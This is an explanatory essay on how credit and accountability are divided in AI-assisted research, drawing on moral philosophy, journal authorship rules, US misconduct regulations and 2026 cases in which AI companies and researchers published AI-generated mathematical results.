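# Credit and accountability for AI-assisted research

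## What credit and accountability are, and how AI separates them

In research, credit is public recognition as the source of a result, and the reputation, priority and rewards that follow. Accountability is the duty to explain and correct a result, and to face sanctions if the work was done badly. For most published work, the same people have both. The authors listed at the head of a paper (the byline) receive the praise and have to reply when someone finds a mistake. AI systems complicate this arrangement because they can do much of the work behind a result, but nobody can dismiss them, fine them or end their careers.

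Suppose a researcher at a university hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, to study ten years of patient records. A company owns the model that runs the agent. The agent picks a question, writes the analysis code and reports that a common blood-pressure drug slows kidney disease. The researcher reads the report, reruns part of the code and submits the paper. A year later, after some doctors have changed what they prescribe, another group finds that the agent counted some patients twice and that the effect disappears without the duplicates.

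It is unclear who deserved the praise during that first year. The agent found the pattern, the researcher decided it was worth publishing, and the company built the system that made the search possible. Who must answer for the error is a separate question. The agent made it but has nothing to lose, and the company may never have seen the records. The researcher did not write the faulty code, but she put her name to the results.

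### Credit, accountability and liability

The credited party is the person, company or AI system named as the source of a result. The philosopher Robert Pennock notes in American Scientist (2024) that scientists have mostly received little money for discoveries, and that recognition from their peers was a large part of the reward. The Royal Society oversaw deposits of sealed reports so that researchers could secure priority before they were ready to publish.

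The most useful definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum the actor has to satisfy, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In the kidney case, the forum could be the journal, the university or the patients. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include possible sanctions. Bovens includes them because he thinks that without them the actor is only volunteering information, but he prefers the word "consequences" because bad publicity can hurt as much as a formal penalty. The answerable party is the person or company that must account to the forum.

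Liability is the part of accountability that a court or regulator can enforce, usually for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against conflating responsibility with liability, because a focus on who must pay compensation leaves out much of what makes responsibility useful. For example, an author whose paper is wrong can owe the field a correction even if nobody has a legal claim.

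None of these duties has to fall on whoever caused the problem. In Pennock's example of a car crash, the brakes may be responsible in the sense of causing it, but the question of blame concerns the mechanic or the developer. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) add in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a society may make someone accountable because they are wealthy, hold a senior position or can explain what happened. So it can be true that the agent made the kidney error, but that doesn't settle who must answer for it.

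### Two older distinctions

Philosophers and sociologists had distinguished these roles well before anyone used AI for research. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), the philosopher David Shoemaker argued that ordinary moral practice contains three kinds of responsibility. Attributability means an attitude or action reflects who someone is, so others may call that person generous or cruel. Answerability means others can assess the reasons the person thought justified an action. Accountability means others can sanction the person for violating a demand that defines their relationship. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Shoemaker's later book describes the three more briefly as evaluations of character, judgment, and regard for others, respectively.

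Shoemaker's examples involve a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George buys Martha her least favorite flowers every anniversary, and she is privately disappointed. In the other, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker takes her reactions to be two ways of holding George responsible, and thinks only the affairs make him accountable. The philosopher Angela Smith disagrees in her reply to Shoemaker, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012). She thinks George is answerable in both examples because his conduct reflects his judgments about what matters, and that Martha reacts more strongly to the affairs because they are worse. Smith concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that sanctions are a stronger response within it.

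If Smith is right, moral blame makes sense only toward someone who can reasonably be expected to give reasons, and a severe sanction does not change that. An AI agent can produce a justification on request, but the philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, holds that answering for a paper requires being in a position to assert its conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods, which he thinks AI systems cannot do. Smith sets legal punishment aside as a different kind of responsibility with its own conditions, so her argument does not prevent a court from making a company pay for an error that no one there can explain. From here on, "accountability" has Bovens's wider sense, which includes both giving reasons and facing consequences.

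In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the role of speaker into three. The animator produces the sounds, the author chooses the sentiments and the words, and the principal is "someone who is committed to what the words say". In casual conversation one person fills all three roles, but Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, gives an example where three people fill them. A press secretary reads a statement that a speechwriter wrote and the head of state is responsible for.

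O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, apply Goffman's scheme to papers written with AI. They rename his "author" role the "designer", since in academic life "author" usually means the principal as well. They argue that AI can share the designer's work of choosing the form and wording, while a human remains the principal. They also point out that a text can gain a second principal. When the BBC, on legal advice, cut a phrase from a recorded lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman, it became partly answerable for the version it broadcast.

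This model suits AI-assisted writing better than automated research, in which AI agents do most of the work, from choosing ideas to writing up results. O'Driscoll and McGreal assume that the human has something to say and the AI helps say it. In the kidney case, the agent also supplied the claim. The researcher can still be the principal, but only because she adopted a position she did not form.

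### Why one name could carry both roles

A scientist who ran her own experiment and wrote it up was connected to the result in four ways. She had done the work, so she deserved the credit, and she understood it well enough to answer questions about it. She could correct it, because she had the notebooks and the skill to repeat the steps. She could also face consequences if it was wrong, which gave her a reason to be careful before publishing. Because one person met all four conditions, there was no need to distinguish credit from accountability.

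The oldest of these connections may be that an author can be punished for a text. Michel Foucault (1969), in *What is an Author?*, claimed that speeches and books acquired real authors, as opposed to mythical or religious ones, only when authors became subject to punishment. Ownership of the text came later. For modern science, Pennock compares signing a paper to endorsing the back of a bank check. By signing, a scientist affirms that she has tested the protocols, data and calculations and will stand by them, and a scientist who fabricates data is like a forger whose checks have bounced.

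The arrangement was under strain before AI arrived. Levy observes that in large medical studies, often no one understands both the overall claim and every component behind it. A statistician may have little grasp of the hypothesis, and a clinician at one trial site may be unable to judge the rest of the project. Some scientific models have grown over so many years that nobody can responsibly answer for them. Still, most parts of a large team's work have at least one person who can explain them. One of Levy's three options for reform is that authors should answer only for their own contribution. In Levy's view, an AI system cannot do even that, so its share of a paper has no one to explain it unless a human takes responsibility for it.

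### Which connections AI breaks

AI most visibly breaks the connection between the name and the labor. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of scientific software, describes a project in which an agent did most of the implementation and debugging under a physicist's supervision. The physicist spent a small fraction of the time but made the decisive judgments, including redesigning the architecture and rejecting a faulty calibration patch. The study concludes that contribution should depend on who was irreplaceable, not on the volume of work, so authorship stays with the physicist. This is one project, and the study relies on its own assessment of which steps were decisive. By the same test, the kidney researcher, whose agent chose the question, would have a much weaker claim to authorship. The test also gets harder to apply as the number of agents grows. *Agentic Economies for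 Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes discoveries that emerge from many agents at several institutions, some proposing ideas and others validating or criticizing them, and calls human authorship models inadequate for crediting these discoveries.

Whether the human still knows the work depends on how she used the system. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) says that a contributor must be able to understand, justify and defend each claim within her contribution, though she need not be able to produce the result from scratch. If a model's output helped decide which method or interpretation to adopt, she must have evaluated that output in a way that fits the task, not just approved the final text. The kidney researcher, who reran part of the code, would meet this standard only if doing so left her able to explain how the analysis matched patients to records.

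*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses two peer reviewers to show how easily the failure escapes notice. One uses AI to polish objections she worked out herself, and the other submits AI-generated objections she could not defend. A rule about AI use treats them alike because both used AI, but only the second has produced what Ye calls "unowned judgment", a judgment that AI shaped and that no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind.

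The ability to correct errors is less affected. A human can always withdraw a paper, and another agent might find the duplicates faster than a person would. But correction depends on records. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that papers state the model version, access date, system prompts and sampling settings, and that standards specify which human is responsible for verifying each AI contribution. *Physics Is All You Need?* recommends publishing a supervision log, like a lab notebook. Without such records, the researcher may be able to retract the result but never learn what went wrong.

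Punishment still applies to people and companies, but it never applied to the AI agent. Pennock writes that if an AI tool fails, we blame it as the cause and try to fix it. Cooper and colleagues, who include the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, repeat her earlier comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The practical danger is that people will blame the machine, or the nearest human, and look no further. On blaming the nearest human, Ye draws on research into "moral crumple zones", cases where a person who had little real control is held responsible.

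People who are accountable for AI-assisted work do not necessarily get full credit for it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes an asymmetry in which people who use AI bear full responsibility for mistakes but share the praise for good results with the system. This gives them a reason to hide what the system did. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely but were reluctant to tell colleagues because they feared looking lazy or careless. If researchers behave the same way, the loss of credit creates an accountability problem, because a journal that does not know an agent wrote the analysis will not know what to ask about.

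### Five ways to divide the roles

Once the two roles can separate, there are five main ways to assign them. Here is how each would look in the kidney case.

- One human holds both roles: the researcher is the author and answers for the double counting, which is the arrangement publishers insist on when they bar AI authors.
- The model gets the credit and a human answers: the paper names the agent as its source, and the researcher signs a statement accepting responsibility for it.
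- A company holds both roles: the developer publishes the finding under its own name and deals with the error.
- A human gets the credit and a company answers: the researcher is the author, but the developer has to explain the fault and compensate anyone it harmed.
- The model gets the credit and nobody answers: the agent's name is on the paper, and no record leads back to whoever ran it.

The last of these can happen without anyone intending it. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifiers for AI scientists, points out that a submission from an AI author looks identical to one from a human, and that accountability cannot be traced without a link from the AI to its operator. It also cites a documented case in which an AI-generated article appeared under a real researcher's name without their knowledge.

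### Four questions for every rule

It is easy to name who is answerable for a piece of research, but readers can learn little from the name alone about whether anyone will catch an error. The four questions below are a way to compare the rules that decide who is named. They follow from the connections described above, but they were developed for this reference and are not an established test.

A rule might require the person accountable for a paper to know enough to defend every claim in it, or only to have a procedure for investigating complaints. Levy notes that a research coordinator who took no part in the study could meet the weaker standard.

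Accountability depends partly on what a person can stop. The physicist in the software project could and did reject a bad patch. Someone who receives a finished paper an hour before the deadline can refuse to sign it, but has little chance of knowing whether they should.

How much work one person is allowed to sign for may turn out to be the most important question, because agents can produce results faster than people can read them. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check of one AI-produced paper takes 40 hours. A person with 1,600 working hours a year can check 40 papers. If the same person signs 400, each gets four hours. Any rule that doesn't limit workload permits this.

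What do they stand to lose? Consequences range from an embarrassing correction to dismissal, damages or the loss of a license, and how much they matter depends on who bears them. A fine that would ruin a researcher may be a minor expense for the company that owns the model. A severe penalty also can't make up for a poor answer to the other questions. If the kidney researcher had four hours and no access to the raw records, the threat of dismissal would have given her a reason to refuse to sign, or to hide the agent's part in the work, but no way to find the duplicates.

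## How authorship rules join credit to responsibility

Journals and scholarly societies join credit to accountability by deciding whose name may appear on a paper. Many medical journals follow the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, or ICMJE. The current text of ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* reserves authorship for people who do all of the following:

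- make a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the study, or to collecting, analyzing or interpreting its data;
- draft the paper, or review its intellectual content critically;
- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for the whole work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Under ICMJE's four criteria, an author earns credit by contributing to the work. Drafting and approving the paper give her a chance to understand it and to stop its publication, and agreeing to be accountable makes her answerable for it afterwards. ICMJE also expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part and to have confidence in their co-authors' work. The accountability criterion covers the whole paper but requires fairly little knowledge of it, since an author need not be able to defend a disputed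 analysis herself. None of the four criteria limits how many papers one person may sign.

ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. In January 2026 it added the section *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations, telling authors not to list AI as an author or cite it as one.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, had taken the same position three years earlier. COPE (2023) reasons that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a submitted work and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licenses. Human authors are therefore fully responsible for everything in the manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced. The American Mathematical Society's publications committee adopted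 the statement, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Authorship in the AI Age*, reports that most publishers follow it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main scholarly society for computing, has a stricter rule. It requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for all the content (ACM, 2023). Authors may use a pen name if ACM has their contact details. According to a later version of the policy, which the mathematician Michael Harris reproduces in *Quick clarification on authorship* (2026), ACM needs those details so that every named author is accountable.

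ACM also bars collective authorship, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* define as crediting a group or community instead of individuals. That would rule out a paper signed only by a company. ICMJE accepts a group name if the paper identifies the members who take credit and responsibility as authors. COPE's reasons do not obviously exclude a company, since a company can own copyright and declare its interests.

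### No accountability, no authorship

All three bodies rely on roughly the same argument. An author must be able to take responsibility for the paper, and an AI system cannot, so it cannot be an author. This is a good argument that the system cannot answer for the paper. But it shows that the system deserves no credit only if we add the premise that nobody should get credit for work they cannot answer for. The policies treat that premise as part of what "author" means and do not defend it separately.

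ACM's rules sometimes separate credit from responsibility. Someone who meets the authorship criteria but dies before publication can still be a co-author, with their estate's permission, although they can no longer answer questions or correct errors. Presumably ACM allows this because the surviving authors can. ACM also allows a researcher under an active publication ban only an acknowledgment, even if they did enough to be an author and can defend the work. ICMJE recommends acknowledging people who collected data or cared for patients, so some public recognition already goes to people who do not answer for the paper.

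A reader of Harris's post uses similar reasoning to defend AI co-authors. The reader argues that because ACM makes every human author responsible for all of the content, a person would still be answerable for every part of the paper if an AI were added to the byline. This would work only if at least one human remained on the byline and could answer for the paper.

Fortnow describes a case that the rules handle badly. You write a paper with a student by email, contributing equally, and then discover that the student has mostly been feeding your emails to ChatGPT and sending back the replies. Fortnow would take the student off the paper but thinks publishing it under one name would feel strange. Under the accountability argument, ChatGPT can't take the student's place because it can't answer for the work, but the remaining author still didn't produce the other half.

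Automated research could leave a paper with no eligible author. ICMJE holds that general supervision of a research group does not by itself qualify someone for authorship. Suppose a scientist supervises an agent this way while it chooses the question, analyzes the data and writes the draft. She can review the paper, approve it and agree to be accountable, but she may not have made a substantial contribution. The agent made that contribution but cannot agree to be accountable. Under a strict reading of the criteria, neither would qualify as an author, yet ICMJE still holds humans responsible for the material. The kidney researcher has a stronger claim to authorship because she reran part of the code and judged the result worth publishing, which arguably counts as interpreting data. Other researchers will be tempted to exaggerate their contributions because publishing requires an author.

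In *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, the legal scholar Inbar Cohen Ganot (2025) proposes keeping credit and responsibility together by extending both to companies. Cohen Ganot agrees that an AI system should not be an author, but argues that copyright and liability both depend on control, and that whoever benefits from exclusive rights in a paper should generally be liable for misconduct in it. If a system's output contributed substantially to the research, its developer might therefore become a co-author and accept liability. The proposal concerns authorship in copyright law, which gives ownership of the text rather than scientific credit for a finding. ACM's present rules would not allow a company to be a co-author.

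### The Leiden Declaration and the choice behind the rule

Mathematicians have debated the human-only rule most openly. In September 2025 about 60 researchers met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics, and a working group of 16 spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, said that no other writing process had involved so much debate for such a short text (Sloman, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, 2026).

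The group makes two recommendations relevant to authorship. One is that when mathematicians publish work that used automated techniques, responsibility for the correctness of the arguments and for complete and accurate citations stays "exclusively with the human authors". The other is that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community" and that automated systems should receive neither.

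The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Declaration, as did the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University. By late November 2026 it had 4,445 signatories, including the Fields medalist Peter Scholze, according to The Next Web. Terence Tao, also a Fields medalist, endorsed it in a public lecture. OpenAI, by contrast, accepted responsibility for the correctness of its system's proofs but rejected human authorship of them.

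The working group gives a reason for its claim about credit that ICMJE, COPE and ACM do not: AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". This argument is about who deserves recognition, so it would still apply if someone found a way to hold an AI system accountable. But it is a stronger reason for crediting the many mathematicians whose published work went into the model than for putting one person's name on a proof because that person entered the prompt.

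Harris belonged to the working group and supports the human-only rule, but denies that it follows from the concept of an author. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026), he argues that authorship is a social convention and that endorsing the Declaration is a political decision, by which he means an expression of shared values.

Part of his evidence comes from the historian Peter Galison's work on physics collaborations, which wrote their own authorship rules. In 1988 the council of a Stanford detector project decided that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of its physics papers, and that the first paper should also include the engineers. A 1994 policy at Fermilab's DØ detector required authors to work twelve hours a week on a mixture of tasks, a number that can't be derived from the concept of an author.

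Harris also personally thinks that only something that intends to be an author should count as one. If a pile of blocks fell and spelled out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he cites the Bhopal disaster, where courts spent decades on claims about a gas leak and nobody proposed finding the storage tank at fault. The comparison works for accountability but not for credit, because tanks don't produce anything that people would want to praise.

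Harris seems right that logic alone does not settle the matter. His examples show that communities can change their rules and keep publishing. Even if the choice is political, some answers may be better than others. Mathematicians can ask what a rule would do in practice, including whether anyone would be available to fix a faulty proof.

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he has not signed the declaration. He imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and formalizes its solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts them. There would then "be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". Gowers suggests that people might get used to theorems without owners, much as most stars are not named after astronomers. If one person prompts a model to solve an important problem and another works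 out how to explain the solution to other mathematicians, Gowers would give most of the credit to the second person, who understands the result but did not find it.

Researchers still have to answer for some things after a proof is formalized. A proof checker such as the programming language Lean verifies every step of a proof, which confirms that the argument establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. The Leiden working group raises this problem, as does *The Human Guarantee*, by the geoscientists Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026). Gowers thinks it is less serious than it was in 2025 because automatic formalization keeps improving. Lean also does not check whether a correct proof omits the earlier work it depends on.

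### What happens when a paper is wrong

Agreeing to be accountable matters only if there are consequences when a paper turns out to be wrong. Someone who finds a problem usually starts by writing to the corresponding author, whom ICMJE expects to remain available after publication to answer criticism and supply data. If the mistake doesn't change the main finding, the journal publishes a correction. If the finding is unreliable, the journal can retract the paper, whether the cause was misconduct or an honest error. The journal would probably retract the kidney paper.

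A publisher can also punish the people involved. ACM investigates alleged violations of its policies and may retract a paper and impose other penalties. Its authorship policy refers to publication bans, which work only on people who need to publish again.

Editors have limited power to find out what happened in a laboratory. When authors cannot agree on who qualifies for the byline, ICMJE guidelines leave the dispute to the institution where they did the work, which usually handles suspected misconduct too. A university can secure notebooks and computer files, and it can interview staff. If a company did the research, it may be the one investigating, even though it had an interest in the result.

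### The US research misconduct rule

Federal regulations (42 CFR Part 93) set out what institutions must do about research misconduct in biomedical and behavioral research funded by the US Public Health Service, including through National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) revised these rules for the first time since 2005, and the new version applies to allegations that institutions receive on or after January 1, 2026.

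The institution first assesses whether an allegation warrants an inquiry. If it does, the institution has 90 days for the inquiry and, if the case goes further, 180 days for a full investigation. It can exceed the inquiry limit if it documents why, and can ask for more time to investigate. It may warn journal editors about unreliable data before it finishes. A senior official at the institution decides the case, and the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews the record. ORI may also respond directly to an allegation before, during or after the institution's process. If ORI finds misconduct, the researcher can appeal to an administrative law judge.

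Research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A finding also requires a significant departure from the field's accepted practices, and proof that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*, a law firm's guide to the revision, sets out the three mental states. Researchers act intentionally when they aim to commit the act, and knowingly when they are aware of it. Under section 93.231, they act recklessly when they proceed "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

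Some uses of AI are clearly misconduct, such as generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way, an example NIH (2026) gives. Unchecked output is harder to classify. A researcher who submits a list of AI-written references without opening any of them is plausibly reckless, since NIH has publicly named invented references as a concern and she can hardly claim she didn't know the risk. If she instead opens five of the sixty references, finds no problems and misses two invented ones among the rest, she has been careless, but it is hard to call her indifferent.

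The proposed version of the rule might have applied to her. It defined recklessness as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk", as Foley & Lardner point out, and checking five references out of sixty may well fall short of proper caution. Under the final wording, even a poor check is some evidence that a researcher was not indifferent. Institutions had asked for examples to distinguish careless from reckless supervision, and the difference will matter more as researchers supervise agents that do most of the work.

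ORI has since issued guidance on generative AI for misconduct proceedings. According to the consultancy Ankura, the August 2026 document creates no new category of AI misconduct and leaves the legal standard unchanged. So institutions still have to compare a researcher's conduct with the accepted practices of her field. If most laboratories come to trust agents after a light check, doing so will no longer depart from accepted practice.

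The kidney researcher would probably not be guilty of misconduct, since the patients her agent counted twice were real and she made some effort to check its code. That may be fair to her, but the federal rule would then do nothing about an error that changed how doctors treated people. *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* warns that unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism might become more common with these tools. The rule does little about false results that nobody intended, knew about or recklessly ignored.

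HHS defines plagiarism as appropriating "another person's" ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. If an agent copies a paragraph from a published paper and the researcher recklessly submits it, she may have plagiarized the paper's author. If she presents the agent's own idea as hers, she has misled readers about its source, but she has probably not taken anything from another person. The rule is therefore much better at protecting people's credit for their work than at ensuring that readers know what a machine did.

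Section 93.102 applies the rule only to institutions that apply for or receive Public Health Service support. A company can be such an institution, because HHS defines "person" to include legal entities. HHS also kept subcontractors in its definition of an institution's members, so a company that works as a subcontractor on a funded study could fall within the rule. A company that only sells a hospital access to an agent probably would not. If an AI developer with no such funding ran the kidney study itself and published the false result, Part 93 would not apply.

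Other funders have their own rules. Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* quote a National Science Foundation definition of misconduct that expressly mentions AI-based tools. That definition, too, covers only work the agency funds or reviews.

Even in the cases it covers, the federal process produces few findings of misconduct. ORI normally publishes about ten a year, but with two weeks left in 2025 it had published two, the fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). The article links the drop to staff cuts and turnover in ORI's leadership. For most authors, a retraction and a damaged reputation are therefore more likely than a federal penalty.

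### Who in a team pays

ICMJE formally makes every author accountable for all aspects of the work. ACM is more realistic and warns authors that it may not hold all of them equally accountable. Federal law can hold people liable for false material they did not produce. In *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard quote the judge in the 2018 case *ORI v. Kreipke*, who held under the older rule that a listed author or principal investigator could be liable merely for recklessly permitting false material to appear. The same reasoning would cover a senior scientist who knows that a junior colleague's AI agent invents data but lets the paper be published anyway.

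Reputation does not follow these rules closely. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi (2019) studied how a retraction affected citations of the co-authors' earlier papers. Eminent co-authors lost few citations, while less eminent ones lost substantially more, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. The name refers to the "Matthew effect", the tendency of famous scientists to receive most of the credit for joint work. Jin and colleagues suggest that readers already have plenty of evidence about the famous scientist, so one bad paper barely changes their opinion, and they infer that the lesser-known colleague was at fault.

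Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that citations to a scientist's earlier work fell by about 10% on average after a retraction. Citations fell more for eminent scientists than for others when the cause was fraud or misconduct, but there was no difference when it was an honest mistake. Mongeon and Larivière (2016), in *Costly Collaborations*, followed 1,123 co-authors of 293 retracted papers and found the strongest effects on first authors, then last authors, and the weakest on middle authors. Citations are an imperfect measure of punishment because they do not show who lost a job or a grant.

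These studies cover teams of people, so applying them to AI-assisted work takes some guesswork. A junior researcher who runs the agents for a well-known professor would seem especially exposed, since readers know least about her and she is closest to the error. Someone who publishes alone using agents has no human colleague to share the loss with.

Zaccagnino and colleagues, who describe themselves as emerging researchers, accept that authors remain accountable whether or not AI assisted them. They worry that people at their career stage may feel compelled to use AI to keep up, even when they need more time to understand their own results. If the pattern that Jin and colleagues found also holds here, the researchers under the most pressure to sign work they have not fully checked will often lose the most when that work fails.

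## How AI companies signed their mathematical results in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released major mathematical results on their own websites, where authorship rules did not bind them and they could put any name on a paper. OpenAI signed as a company, while Anthropic presented its model, Claude, as an author. Researchers outside the companies continued to sign papers themselves, even when a model had supplied the main ideas.

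### The company as author

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The technical paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. After Lance Fortnow's co-blogger named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, contacted Fortnow about it. Fortnow writes in *Authorship in the AI Age* that Bubeck said the whole company had achieved the result and that people shouldn't single out those "at the end of the funnel".

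Bubeck's reason is that many people at OpenAI built and trained the model, and a byline naming only the last few contributors would give them credit for everyone else's work. Fortnow agrees in this case. He compares the paper to the one that verified the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line but lists nearly three thousand people at the end. He thinks that if OpenAI formally publishes its paper, it should likewise list everyone who worked on the model, with at least one corresponding author to handle conflicts of interest and copyright.

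The people who checked the proof matter more for accountability, because they are the ones a reader with a question would most want to reach. Bubeck's argument is a good reason not to give them all the praise, but OpenAI could have followed it and still named them as the checkers. One commenter on Fortnow's post suspected that the company left out the names as marketing before a stock market listing. Both reasons could have played a part, and outsiders can't tell how much either one mattered.

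Fortnow would not extend the company's claim to models that anyone can use. He regards a model as a tool once OpenAI releases it, and thinks an outsider who solves a problem with a single prompt should disclose the model's role but need not add OpenAI as a co-author. This is practical, but it makes authorship depend on who has access to the model. If the same prompt produced the same proof before and after the release, the author would change from OpenAI to whoever typed the prompt.

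### The model as author

Anthropic soon announced its own disproof of the Erdős conjecture, and a commenter on Fortnow's post noted that this one had "Claude" as an author. A more prominent case followed in August, after an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from an earlier bound of 41.6%.

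Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the write-up as Claude's paper. Two of the company's mathematicians validated it and wrote a separate informal note that states the proof concisely for experts. Claude also wrote a version of the proof that a computer can check. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper on short notice.

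Readers can learn a good deal from this about who did what, but it is less clear who has to answer for the paper. A mathematician who validates a proof vouches that it is correct, but does not necessarily agree to handle later complaints or add a missing reference. Conrey and Goldston were doing the company a favor, so it would be strange to blame them for an error. A reader with a complaint would presumably write to Anthropic, since it published the paper and its employees checked it.

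In February 2026, four theoretical physicists had tried a compromise by posting a paper with a fifth author, Kevin Weil, a product manager at OpenAI. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett write in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that the paper included Weil "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which the physicists had used extensively. Unlike a model, a human representative can sign a copyright form and reply to critics, but the byline then names a person for a contribution that a model made.

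Anthropic's staff have sometimes claimed credit for results found with Claude. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in the first person: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge had released millions of lines of Lean code but no formal paper at that point. The proof took up more than 250,000 pages, far more than one person could read closely, so although Alpöge can claim the discovery and take responsibility for it, he has to rely on the proof checker for most of the details.

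### Human authors who disclose what the AI did

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Earlier methods either used randomness or were very slightly slower. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades and says his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on it.

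In a passage that Aaronson quotes, the three authors write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument carefully, then worked to simplify and clarify it.

So a reader knows that the model found the method and has three people to ask about it. It is less clear whether the three qualify as authors under ACM's rules, which require a substantial intellectual contribution, because they have disclaimed nearly all of the main ideas. But checking a difficult proof and making it readable takes expertise, and ACM's criteria mention analysis and revision as well as conception. Gowers would readily call them authors, since he would give most of the credit to whoever explains a machine's proof to other mathematicians.

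Other papers disclose a more mixed division of labor. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra" and verified the correctness and originality of everything, including the references. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) describes its use of AI almost section by section. Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft one section and complete an analysis in an appendix, while GPT-6 Astra helped refine the algorithm for part of a theorem. The authors say they checked every proof and every cited result against the original sources, and they take full responsibility for the content. They also point readers to a competing paper that appeared while they were preparing theirs and reached matching bounds by different techniques.

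These are the authors' own accounts, and readers cannot easily confirm how thorough the checks were. Still, both groups vouch for their use of other people's work as well as the correctness of their proofs. OpenAI had made a narrower promise that summer.

### OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in a 249-page document whose abstract credits "an internal OpenAI model". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found the arguments. Humans used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each solution. It estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at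 its commercial rates. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that this estimate excludes training the model and the human work around it.

OpenAI credited the model with the arguments on the grounds that attribution should reflect how a result was produced. It argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system "would misrepresent" what the system did and what real human intellectual work is. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and the company wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness".

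A co-author of the Leiden Declaration objected in a private message, which Harris published in *Quick clarification on authorship*, that it was "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's human team to take "all responsibility and no credit". OpenAI gave up very little by declining credit for the arguments, though declining praise while accepting blame usually looks like modesty. It still received plenty of credit for Astra, the system that produced them. When people hear that Astra solved ten open problems, they think better of the company that is about to sell it, and a list of human authors would have made that advertisement weaker.

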